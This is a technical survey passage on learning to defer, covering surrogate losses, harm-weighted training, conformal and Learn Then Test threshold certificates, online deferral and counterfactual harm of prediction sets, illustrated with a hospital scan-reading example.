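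Their one-vs-all loss gives every score its own yes-or-no question. With $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is small when $t$ is large, the loss is

$$L=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{i\neq y}\phi(-g_i)+\begin{cases}\phi(g_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if the human was right,}\\ \phi(-g_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if the human was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

This loss is also consistent. Its last term is an ordinary logistic regression for whether the human will be right, so the estimated probability, $1/(1+e^{-g_{\text{defer}}})$, always lies between 0 and 1. A deferral score of 1 gives an estimate of 73%, whatever the other scores are.

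In the same simulation, the average gap between the human's predicted and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with the newer loss, compared with 7.6 for the earlier loss with its estimates capped at 100%. A drawback of the newer loss is that the labels' probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The simulated human's errors in these tests depended on the class of the image, which is an easier pattern to learn than a real reader's lapses.

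### When training misses a perfect pair

Consistency gives no guarantee for a model that can represent only some functions, and every real model has this limit. Suppose that 600 of a hospital's scans come from an old scanner, on which disease looks bright, and 400 from a new one, on which it looks dark. The human reads every old scan correctly but only half of the new ones. The classifier is too simple to learn both patterns. If it learns "dark means disease", the hospital can automate the new scans, defer the old ones and read all 1,000 correctly. But a classifier trained for its own accuracy learns "bright means disease", because that is right on 600 scans rather than 400. With that classifier, the hospital can read at most 800 scans correctly, whichever ones it defers.

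In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) tested earlier methods in situations like this. They generated data for which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule, each comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff, could together make no errors. None of the methods they tested found a pair close to zero error.

When the human was right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss falls as the system gives more probability to the true label or to "defer". These two probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so the loss on such a case can't go below $2\log 2\approx 1.39$, even if the system makes the perfect decision. Training therefore keeps adjusting the classifier to fit scans that the human will read anyway.

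Finding a perfect linear classifier is easy when one exists, but finding a good pair of classifier and deferral rule is hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP coincide, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses a human who always answers "no". Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when a case passes two linear tests. A perfect pair then defers every case that fails the second test, where the human's "no" is correct, and applies the first test to the rest. An efficient algorithm for finding good pairs could therefore also learn combinations of two linear tests, a problem already known to be hard.

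This is a worst-case result, and moderately large problems are still solvable exactly. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. For each training case $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the rule defers it and $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong. The program minimises

$$\sum_i \big(u_i+r_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{human wrong on } i\}\big),\qquad u_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad u_i\ge 0,$$

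so that $u_i$ is 1 only for an automated case that the classifier gets wrong. They point out that any linear constraint is easy to add, such as a cap on deferrals. A limit on harm is linear too: the sum of $u_i$ over the cases that the human got right must be at most $\alpha n$, for $n$ training cases. That enforces the limit exactly on the training cases, though not on new ones.

For larger problems they proposed a new loss,

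$$L=-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}\{\text{human right}\}\,p_{\text{defer}}\big).$$

When the human was right, the network can now reach zero loss by giving its whole share to the true label, to "defer", or to any mixture of the two. For the scan with scores of 2, 0 and 1, the loss is 0.19 if the human was right and 0.82 if the human was wrong. The classifier can ignore the old scanner's images without increasing the loss.

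On data with a perfect linear pair, both the exact program and the new loss came close to zero error. On 1,000 noisier cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact program's error rate was 11.2%, the new loss's was 17.8% and the best earlier method's was 21.4%. The new loss is not convex, so training can settle on a poor solution, although it did not in the perfect linear case.

A classifier that complements the human is a worse classifier on its own. In the two-scanner example, it misreads every old scan, so the hospital would have no safe fallback when the reader is away. Mozannar and colleagues offer a version that adds ordinary classification loss on all cases, but the guarantee no longer holds for it.

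### Guarantees for limited models

Mozannar and colleagues could not say whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They placed it in a family of losses,

$$L=c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_{\text{defer}}),$$

where $c$ is the cost of deferring the case, between 0 and 1, and $\Psi$ is a decreasing function. Setting $\Psi(t)=-\log t$, and $c$ to 1 when the human is wrong and 0 otherwise, gives half the 2023 loss.

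Their bounds apply to common linear models and neural networks, and they hold even when training stops short of the minimum loss. For the logarithmic version, if the average loss is within $\delta$ of the best the model can achieve, the deferral error is within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of its own best, apart from a correction that vanishes for unrestricted models. A gap of 0.005 in the loss then guarantees only that the error rate is within 10 percentage points of its best. With $\Psi(t)=1-t$, the bound for a yes-or-no question is $3\delta$, or 1.5 points for the same gap, and it covers any deferral cost, including a fee for each review.

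A tighter bound doesn't make a loss easier to train. The linear version gives a weak training signal when the network assigns only a small share to acceptable options. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, tested a linear loss of this form with 8 to 32 simulated experts. The resulting classifier labeled about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than guessing. The linear version did well in Mao and colleagues' tests with a single human. Their six losses differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three real datasets, so the choice among them seems to matter mainly when the model is too simple for the task and a nearly perfect pair exists.

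### Training together or in stages

Many hospitals buy a classifier they can't retrain, so they can only use staged training, which fits the deferral rule after the classifier is fixed. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) asked how much accuracy staged training loses compared with training the classifier and the deferral rule together.

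How much worse staged training can be than joint training depends on the classifier's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that its class of models can label in every possible way. For any class with dimension $d$, some combination of data and human makes the gap at least $1/(d+1)$. For a linear classifier with nine inputs and a cutoff, $d$ is 10 and the gap can be 9 percentage points. For suitably chosen classes, the gap is provably never more than the deferral rule's dimension divided by the classifier's. A rich classifier has less to gain from complementing the human, because it can learn both scanners' patterns. In image experiments, the advantage of joint training shrank as the network grew.

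Joint training also needs the human's answer on every training case, whereas a staged classifier can learn from scans that the human never read. When only a small share of the images had human answers, staged training did better. Mozannar and Sontag partly solved this problem by using people's answers on 5,000 images to train a model of when people err. They then filled in the missing answers for 50,000 other images and trained jointly. The system was right 96.3% of the time, versus 95.1% for the method that compares two confidences.

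The hospital can also choose which scans the human reads. The method of Charusaie and colleagues starts with a set of candidate models of the human's errors. It repeatedly asks the human to read cases on which the candidates disagree, and discards the candidates that prove wrong. The number of human answers needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas their bound for randomly chosen cases grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. Lowering the target error rate from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of answers needed with this method and multiplies the bound for random cases by 200.

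That comparison makes active querying look better than it should, because only its bound assumes that a perfect pair exists and that the recorded data determine exactly when the human errs. The second assumption fails when the human uses information missing from the data. For example, a reader who does better on patients with old notes will look inconsistent if the data omit those notes, and the method could then discard every candidate.

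In May 2026, Soen and colleagues proposed a different way to fit the rule for a fixed classifier. Their method creates two reweighted versions of the data, one emphasising cases the classifier gets right and the other cases the human gets right. It then trains a scorer to tell the two versions apart and defers the cases that look more like those in the human's version. Once trained, the scorer needs only the classifier's output, and the hospital can change the deferral rate by moving a threshold.

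The consistency proof covers only plain right-or-wrong losses and one deferral cost at a time. The reason is clear in the limiting case where each version keeps only the correct cases. With a squared loss, the scorer then ranks cases by $(m-h)/(m+h)$ instead of $m-h$. Both formulas give the same answer about which decider is better, but they can differ on which cases to defer first when time is short. Group C, where deferral gains 15 correct readings per 100, scores −0.11. A harder case type with many possible labels, where the classifier is right 20% of the time and the human 32%, scores −0.23, so it would go to the human first even though deferral gains only 12 per 100.

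The method performed well across many thresholds. In tests where a larger model stood in for the human, all methods performed similarly on clean data, and this method usually ranked first or second on corrupted or specialised data. The closest alternative in performance was learning to predict the score of +1, −1 or 0 described earlier. That approach ranked first in two settings but failed badly in a third, which used tissue images and a specialist expert.

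### Deferring without training a rule

A hospital with very few human answers to train on may do better without a trained deferral rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn a ready-made classifier's output into a prediction set. If the set contains only one label, the system assigns it, and if there are several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

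On CIFAR-10 images with several experts, this method came within 0.3 percentage points of the best trained method with 1,500 answers from each expert, while the trained methods used 50,000. It deferred between 49% and 64% of the images, whereas the trained methods deferred all of them. On skin lesions with simulated experts, it was the most accurate method with two of three networks. Bary and colleagues estimate that the strongest trained method needs between 11,000 and 26,000 answers per expert to reliably overtake theirs on CIFAR-10, depending on whether the classifier is trained beforehand.

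The method assumes that an expert is equally good on every case with the same true label. This assumption could hardly hurt the method in the CIFAR-10 test, because the experts' training answers were generated from their error rates for each class, so the trained rules had no finer pattern to find. The limitation would be severe in the hospital. With one reader and two labels, every uncertain scan has the same set of possible labels, "yes" and "no", so the method reduces to a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

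### Several experts

With several humans, the accuracy-optimal rule compares the classifier's confidence with the accuracy of the best human for the case. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds one "defer" option per expert and rewards deferring to every expert who was right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this loss stays consistent but trains badly. If the classifier is right 85% of the time and ten experts are each right 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the classifier's answer gets a share of $0.85/9=0.094$ and each expert gets 0.089, which is the correct order but a tiny margin. A case that all ten experts got right also affects the network eleven times as strongly as one that none got right.

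One remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. Training then lowers the scores of all other correct experts, and an expert whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, a rule trained this way never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right.

Their own loss uses ordinary classification loss for the labels and a separate logistic regression for each expert's accuracy, so adding experts doesn't disturb the classifier. As the number of simulated, largely redundant experts on CIFAR-10 rose from 8 to 32, accuracy stayed at about 92%, while the obvious extension's fell from 82% to 71%. With real annotators the difference was much smaller, 96.2% compared with about 95.6%.

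The 2026 loss thus returns to estimating $m$ and $h$ separately, which gives the hospital the numbers it needs for its thresholds but loses some of the benefit of joint training. If the classifier and the experts' models share no parameters, staged training would produce the same classifier. In the two-scanner example, that classifier would learn the "bright" pattern and miss the perfect pair.

### Adding harm to the loss

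All these guarantees concern average error. Training with a consistent loss leads to the accuracy-optimal rule, which in the hospital defers only group C and harms 45 patients relative to the human alone. More data would not lower that number, because the loss penalizes a misreading the human would have avoided the same as any other misreading.

The repair is to change the costs. Give a wrong final answer a cost of 1, and add $\lambda$ when the classifier is wrong on a training case that the human got right. For one kind of case, the expected costs are

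$$\text{automate: }(1-m)+\lambda q_{\text{human}},\qquad \text{defer: }1-h.$$

Automating is cheaper exactly when $m-h>\lambda q_{\text{human}}$, which is the harm-averse rule.

Mozannar and Sontag prove consistency for a version of their loss with arbitrary costs. It multiplies the log share of each option by the amount that option saves compared with the most expensive one. When the human was wrong, only the true label saves anything, and it saves 1. When the human was right, the true label and "defer" each save $1+\lambda$. The loss therefore becomes

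$$L_\lambda=\big(1+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{human right}\}\big)\,L,$$

which is the original loss with extra weight on every case that the human got right. The weights that now compete are $m+\lambda P(\text{both right})$ for the classifier's answer and $(1+\lambda)h$ for deferring:

| Group | Answer, $\lambda=0$ | Defer, $\lambda=0$ | Answer, $\lambda=1$ | Defer, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
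| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

At $\lambda=1$ the system defers groups B and C, as the harm-averse rule requires, and the number of harmed patients falls to 15.

The same fix works for the other consistent losses. A system's harm-weighted error is its ordinary error count, except that each error on a case the human got right counts $1+\lambda$ times. At $\lambda=1$, the hospital can put those cases in the training file twice. The guarantees still hold because they apply to any distribution of cases, including this altered one. With several experts, the weight depends on whether the baseline human was right, since sending a case that human read correctly to a colleague who misreads it also counts as harm.

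Mozannar and Sontag's paper includes a similar-looking tuning parameter, also called $\alpha$, that works differently. On cases the human got right, it multiplies only the first term of the loss, so lowering it encourages deferral even when the classifier is also right. With unlimited data, a value of 0.9 would already make the system defer all three groups.

Reweighting distorts the estimates by making the human look more accurate than they are. At $\lambda=1$, a reader who is right 80% of the time appears to be right 89% of the time. If $h'$ is the accuracy estimated from the weighted data, the true accuracy is $h'/(1+\lambda-\lambda h')$. If a model has filled in missing human answers, the weights also depend on its assumptions about how often the human and the classifier err together.

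Joint training can also produce the odd result that the general theorem allowed, in which an automated answer is less likely to be right but does less harm. A hospital that keeps the classifier fixed to avoid this can still train the deferral rule. It scores each past case $1+\lambda$ if only the human was right, −1 if only the classifier was right and 0 otherwise, then defers to the human wherever the predicted average score is positive.

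In each version, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for harm but does not limit how much harm can occur. A rule trained on a few thousand scans may misidentify the kinds of case where the human is better, and its harm rate on new patients can then exceed its rate on the training data.

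## Setting the threshold from a limited sample

In the hospital's records, automating group A harms 15 of 1,000 patients. Another 1,000 scans from the same hospital might show 9 or 22 patients harmed, so a threshold that meets a 2% limit on one sample may violate it on the next. Conformal risk control accounts for this variation when choosing the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed the method for already trained models in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It needs held-out cases, which are cases not used to train the classifier or the deferral rule.

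### From a count to a threshold

Suppose the hospital automates a scan when the classifier's confidence exceeds $t$ and defers it otherwise. Each of the $n$ held-out scans then has the loss

$$L_i(t)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{confidence}_i>t,\ \text{human right on } i,\ \text{classifier wrong on } i\}.$$

The hospital uses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

and defers everything if no $t$ passes. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next patient as harmed. This corrects for the size of the sample, since it matters little with 1,000 scans and a great deal with 50.

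The theorem requires a loss that has an upper limit, never rises as $t$ rises, and is at most $\alpha$ at the highest threshold. The harm loss meets these conditions. It is never more than 1, and a loss of 1 drops to 0 when $t$ reaches the scan's confidence and then stays there. At $t=1$ the hospital defers every scan, so every loss is 0. The loss must also be right-continuous, meaning that it already has its lower value at the point where it drops. The rule therefore automates when confidence exceeds $t$, not when it equals $t$. To limit the harm from shortlists, Straitouri and colleagues had already used a loss that includes the human's own answer.

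The proof compares the hospital's threshold with $t^*$, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the next patient, is at most $\alpha$. The hospital can't see the next patient's loss and assumes the worst, so any threshold that passes its test also keeps this average at or below $\alpha$. Its threshold is therefore at least $t^*$. Suppose the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The next patient is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so the expected loss at $t^*$ is at most $\alpha$. Since the loss never rises with $t$, the expected loss at the hospital's threshold is also at most $\alpha$.

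*CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents that operate phone apps, and gives a shorter proof that omits $t^*$. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the held-out ones at the chosen threshold, which is invalid because the choice of threshold depends on the held-out cases and not on the new one. The conclusion still holds if the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but the proof never uses this condition, and the guarantee can fail without it.

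Automating group A meets the 2% limit on the 1,000 scans, since 16/1,001 is 1.6%. Adding group B would exceed it, since 46/1,001 is 4.6%. The hospital therefore sets $t=0.85$ and automates only group A.

The best rule for known accuracies also automated a sixth of group B. The hospital can nearly match this by adding a tiny random number to each scan's confidence to break ties. The test allows 19 harmful cases, so the hospital can work through group B in random order until just before the fifth harmful case, which comes after about 48 scans on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2/(n+1)$ when the cases are independent and ties have probability zero. This lower bound is 1.8% here, so the method leaves little of the allowance unused.

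With only 200 scans, a threshold passes with at most three harmful cases (4/201 is just under 2%). Group A would produce three on average, so whether the hospital can automate it depends largely on chance. With fewer than 49 scans, no threshold passes even if the sample contains no harmful cases, because $1/(n+1)$ is already more than 2%.

### Average, confident and subgroup limits

The guarantee applies to the average harm rate over the samples the hospital might have drawn. Suppose the rates in its records are exactly right and it draws 200 scans at random. In about 63% of samples, it automates group A alone, for a harm rate of 1.5%. In 35%, it defers everything. The other 2% contain very few harmful cases, so it automates group B as well, for a harm rate of 4.5%. The average harm rate is about 1.0%, well within the limit, but a hospital that drew one of those 2% of samples would exceed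 the limit for as long as it kept the threshold.

A hospital may prefer to be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees of this form. For harm as a share of all cases, an exact binomial bound is enough. This bound is the largest harm rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing a count as low as the one observed. For 15 harmful cases in 1,000, the bound is about 2.3%, which is above the 2% limit, so group A fails. If the true rate were 2%, about 15% of samples this size would contain 15 or fewer harmful cases, which is too many to rule that rate out. At the same observed rate of 1.5%, the hospital would need roughly 2,200 scans to pass.

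For a 2% limit, the largest numbers of harmful cases that pass are:

| Held-out cases | Limit on average | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | None passes |
| 149 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 83 |

Neither kind of limit is guaranteed to hold within a particular subgroup. At $t=0.85$, all the harmed patients are in group A, where the harm rate is 3%. Nobody can guarantee a limit within every possible subgroup, because the harmed patients are themselves a subgroup. But the hospital can name some groups in advance and find a threshold for each from that group's own scans. If it wants a single threshold for everyone, using the highest of these keeps every group within its limit on average. A small group may have too few scans for this method to automate any cases. A group that makes up 4% of patients supplies only 40 of the 1,000 scans, fewer than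 the 49 needed under a 2% limit.

### Harm per automated case

A hospital might also want to limit harm as a share of automated cases, because adding easy deferred cases to the denominator makes any system look safer. In the records, this rate is 5.6% when the hospital automates groups A and B, and 3% when it automates only A. Raising the threshold lowers the rate here, but it can also increase it. If automating group B harmed nobody, raising the threshold to automate only A would increase the rate from 1.9% (15/800) to 3%.

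Conformal risk control loses its guarantee when the loss can rise with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such losses for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any higher one, so that it never rises as the threshold increases.

However, the repair is useless for controlling harm per automated case. If an automated case has a loss of 1 with harm and 0 without harm, and a deferred case has a loss of $\alpha$, then the average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the harm rate among automated cases is at most $\alpha$. But the rule defers every case at a high enough threshold, so every repaired loss is at least $\alpha$. The correction for sample size then raises the average above $\alpha$, and the hospital has to defer everything. *Conformal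 Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts only the average loss. The second method has a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data.

Learn Then Test avoids the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. For each threshold, the hospital counts the harmful cases among the automated ones and calculates a p-value, the chance of a count that low if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Testing many thresholds at the 5% level would let some unsafe ones pass by luck. One remedy is to fix the order of the tests before looking at the data, start with the thresholds most likely to be safe, and stop at the first failure. The hospital can then accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

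With a limit of 5% harm per automated case, group A has 15 harmful cases in 500 and a p-value of about 0.02, so it passes. Groups A and B together fail because their harm rate in the sample is already above 5%. If the first threshold in the sequence is very high, it automates too few cases to pass the test. At this limit, it must automate at least 59 held-out cases, because 58 cases with no harm still give a p-value above 0.05.

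The same tests work when the hospital must choose two numbers at once, such as separate cutoffs for an automated "yes" and an automated "no". *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical records, uses conformal risk control when it sets one threshold and Learn Then Test when it sets two.

Some certificates bound the classifier's errors without accounting for the human. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) certifies a language model's error rate on the questions it answers without a human. A bound on errors also bounds harm, but more loosely. For group A, the exact 95% bound is about 5.8% for errors and 4.6% for harm.

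A less demanding method is available if an average guarantee is enough. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a rule for choosing thresholds keeps the average loss within its limit, apart from a small excess, if removing one held-out case barely changes the resulting loss. In a test with 1,000 photographs and a target of 90% accuracy on automated cases, the estimated excess was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction for the excess and just above 90% with it, while Learn Then Test was much more cautious and automated fewer images. The argument also applies to harm if one counts only the errors that the human would have avoided. However, the excess is estimated by resampling the held-out cases, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work.

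### A certificate for lung nodules

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, August 2026) applies such a guarantee to a medical task. A language model classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant from a short written description. After calibration, the system accepts the model's answer when the probability of malignancy is at most 0.22 or at least 0.78. It sends the rest to a second model trained on the CT images, so no human decides any case. The system accepted the language model's answer for 76.5% of the 955 nodules.

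The certificate covers the error rate of the whole system. It adds a margin to the observed rate,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of being wrong. Islam and colleagues split the nodules into five parts of 191 and calculated a certificate on each. With $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 8.9 percentage points. The average error was 13.1%, certified at 21.9%, and the worst part had an error of 16.8%, certified at 25.6%.

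The exact binomial bound is tighter than this one and needs no more assumptions, though they describe this one as the tightest available without further assumptions. For 25 errors in 191, which is the average rate, the exact bound is about 18%.

A more serious problem is that they chose the threshold from the pooled predictions for all five parts, including the part on which they then calculated each certificate. The formula holds only for a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the data. They tried 51 thresholds, and correcting for that many raises the margin to 13.5 points and the average certificate to 26.6%. Using the exact binomial bound with the same correction lowers the average to about 22%, which is close to the published figure, though the published calculation doesn't justify it. The formula also assumes independent cases, but some patients contributed several nodules.

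Even a valid certificate of 22% would not rule out that the combined system is worse than the second model alone, which had an error rate of 14.9%. To certify harm relative to the second model, Islam and colleagues would need to count the nodules that the language model decided wrongly and the second model would have got right. They ran both models on the whole dataset, so they could do this without collecting new data.

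### When cases or people change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a change of staff breaks that assumption. If only the mix of cases changes, the hospital can correct for it with weights. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common cases of kind $x$ have become. For a new case of kind $x$, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smallest $t$ for which

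$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)L_i(t)+w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha.$$

Suppose group A grows from 50% to 70% of scans while B shrinks to 20% and C to 10%, so the weight for group A is 1.4. For a new scan in that group, automating A gives $(1.4\times15+1.4)/1{,}001.4$, or 2.2%, and no longer passes. The harm rate has risen even though the scans are easier on average, because the hospital automates more of them and deferral protects fewer patients.

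Weights can't correct for a change in the readers or the classifier. Suppose that, after further training, the readers correctly read all 20 scans in group A that the classifier misreads. Automating the group then harms 20 patients in 1,000 instead of 15, even though the classifier and the patients haven't changed. The old threshold would fail the test, because 21/1,001 is just above 2%. The hospital would find this out only if the retrained readers read a new sample of scans on their own.

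For arbitrary changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the harm rate using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The harm rate is at most $\alpha$ plus the sum of the distances between each held-out case and the new one. This bound is weak for large samples. With 1,000 held-out cases, a distance of 0.0001 for each adds 10 percentage points. If the held-out cases all come from one distribution and are independent of the new case, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the distance $d$ between the old and new distributions, so the harm rate is at most $\alpha+d$, though a hospital rarely knows $d$.

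### Learning while the cases arrive

Online methods keep adjusting the deferral rule as cases arrive. Their guarantees limit regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison rule. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with the best fixed linear rule chosen after seeing all the cases. The cases can change arbitrarily, and experts can come and go or become less accurate. Over $T$ cases, the expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average excess loss per case shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, becoming ten times smaller with a thousand times as many cases. The proof assumes that a single linear rule does as well on the training loss as the best choice for each case.

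The system learns only whether the decider it chose was right, so it sometimes has to try the alternatives at random. In the version with the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee, the chance of a random choice on case number $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. For the 1,000th patient, that is 10%. With "yes", "no" and "defer" as the options, two thirds of the random choices are diagnoses, so nearly 7% of patients at that stage would get a diagnosis picked at random. Random choices are easier to accept when sorting news articles, the main test in the paper. In that test, the system sent 100,000 articles to a classifier or to three simulated experts whose areas of knowledge shifted over time, and it mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify. The test used a different update rule from the one the theory covers.

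Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, $\sqrt{T}$, but under a condition that excludes useful deferral. Each label's score is its probability, and each available expert's score is 1 minus their expected cost, which is their accuracy if consultations are free. The condition requires the best option to hold at least $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ of the total score on every case. The label scores add up to 1, so an expert can never hold more than half of the total, and the best option must always be a label. For 10,000 cases, the condition also implies that any available human is right at most about 1% of the time. Dang and colleagues call it a theoretical regime and don't claim that it held in their tests.

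In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues proved a rate of $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$ for numerical predictions, where the system can correct an expert's answer before using it. If a weather forecaster's predictions are always a few degrees too high, for example, the system can learn to subtract the difference. The comparison is also more demanding, because the best available expert and correction can change with every case. But the proof assumes that errors are bounded, that expected losses are linear in the recorded features, and that the true outcome becomes known every time. It also assumes that asking an expert doesn't affect the outcome. That is reasonable for the weather or for the correct reading of a scan, but not for a patient's survival if the doctor who reads the scan also chooses the treatment.

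Low regret doesn't limit harm if the loss counts only wrong readings. Ordinary training can give harm extra weight, but that is difficult here. Calculating the weighted loss on an automated case requires knowing whether the human would have been right, and the system gets the human's answer only when it defers.

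## Giving the human a shortlist instead of the whole decision

Deferral gives the whole decision on a case to either the classifier or the human. A system can also split the decision, with the classifier ruling out some labels and the human choosing among the rest. The remaining labels form a prediction set, a shortlist that should contain the true label. Straitouri and colleagues mention a Google tool that shortlists skin conditions this way from photographs and the patient's history. In one study, the tool improved diagnoses by physicians and nurses in one of every eight to ten cases.

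### From one label to all of them

Their own system always lists the classifier's most probable label, plus every other label with a probability of at least $1-t$, for a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The human must choose from the list. At $t=0$ the list has one label, so the classifier decides the case. At $t=1$ the list has every label, which is the same as deferring the case.

A yes-or-no question leaves nothing between these extremes, since a list can only have one label or both. So suppose that the 200 scans in group C need one of four diagnoses, and that the four joint outcomes are the same as before. The classifier gives its four labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 on every scan. If these are all calibrated, its first choice is right on 120 scans, its second on 50, its third on 20 and its fourth on 10. A threshold of 0.8 then gives every scan a list of two labels. The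 human's correct answers might be spread like this:

| Labels on the list | True label listed | Human right alone, true label missing | Human wrong alone, true label listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 170 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 190 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 50 |

A list of two labels harms at least 15 patients, because it omits the correct diagnosis that the human would otherwise have chosen. The list may also help, since it includes the true label on 35 scans that the human would have misread. It beats deferral only if it helps the human avoid more errors on those 35 scans than it causes on others.

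The hospital could limit harm from missing labels without any data on the human. If 95% of lists contain the true label, at most 5% of patients can be harmed this way. This bound is cautious, like the earlier one on the classifier's errors. The true label is missing from 30 of the two-label lists, but the human would have been wrong anyway on half of those scans.

### Harm when the true label is on the list

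A list might also mislead someone even when it contains the right answer. A reader who would have correctly diagnosed pneumonia might see "tumour" listed as the only alternative and choose it to be safe. Counting such cases requires knowing how the same reader would have answered with a different list.

Straitouri and colleagues formalize this question with a structural causal model, a set of equations for what determines each quantity. One hidden variable represents everything about the case and determines both its data and its true label. A second, independent hidden variable represents everything about the human. The data and the threshold determine the list, and the human's answer depends on the list and both hidden variables. The counterfactual question is whether the answer would change if the list changed and both hidden variables stayed the same. No experiment can observe this, because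 a person who has already judged a scan with one list can't judge it for the first time with another.

Their first assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, fills the gap. Take two lists that both contain the true label, one of them a shortened version of the other. The assumption is that anyone who would be right with the longer list would also be right with the shorter one. A list containing the true label then never does harm, so the harm on a case is simply

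$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{human right alone, and true label missing from the list}\}.$$

The hospital can calculate this from the classifier's output and its records of people working alone. The two-label list harms exactly 15 patients.

Pure deferral satisfies the assumption if people decide deferred cases as they would alone. It uses only one-label lists and full lists. If a one-label list contains the true label, the answer must be right, so it can't be worse than the answer from a full list. The formula then counts the automated cases that the human would have got right and the classifier gets wrong, which is the harm from deferral derived earlier.

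The condition about people's behaviour is part of the causal model, where the system can influence the human only through the list. Giving the human a full list is therefore equivalent to having no system. If real readers treat deferred cases differently than they would without the system, the formula leaves out any resulting harm.

### An assumption that experiments can test

Interventional monotonicity is weaker. It requires only that, for each kind of case, people are right at least as often with the shorter list as with the longer one, provided both contain the true label. An experiment can test this by giving different lists to different people.

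*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports such an experiment, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants about 1,200 noisy photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. The answers covered every possible list for each photograph. Unless the photographs were too easy, people were more often right with shorter lists. The later paper repeated the analysis separately for each true label, with the same result. There were too few answers to test each photograph separately, so both analyses grouped photographs of similar difficulty, which could have hidden exceptions on a few of them.

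Even a perfect result would not establish the stronger assumption. Suppose a trial at the hospital shows that readers are right on 156 of the 170 scans whose two-label list contains the true label, compared with 135 of the same scans when they work alone. With the lists, readers might have corrected 21 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 35 and spoiled 14. The same limitation applies to a related assumption in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026), that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Trial data can refute this assumption by showing that patients did better on average with the model that was wrong about them, but can't confirm it for individuals.

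With only the weaker assumption, Straitouri and colleagues can bound the average harm but not calculate it:

$$P(\text{right alone, label missing})\;\le\;\text{harm}\;\le\;P(\text{right alone, label missing})+P(\text{wrong alone, label listed}).$$

The upper bound holds because, when the list contains the true label, the number of answers it changes from right to wrong can't exceed the number people get wrong with it. By assumption, people make no more errors with the list than they would alone.

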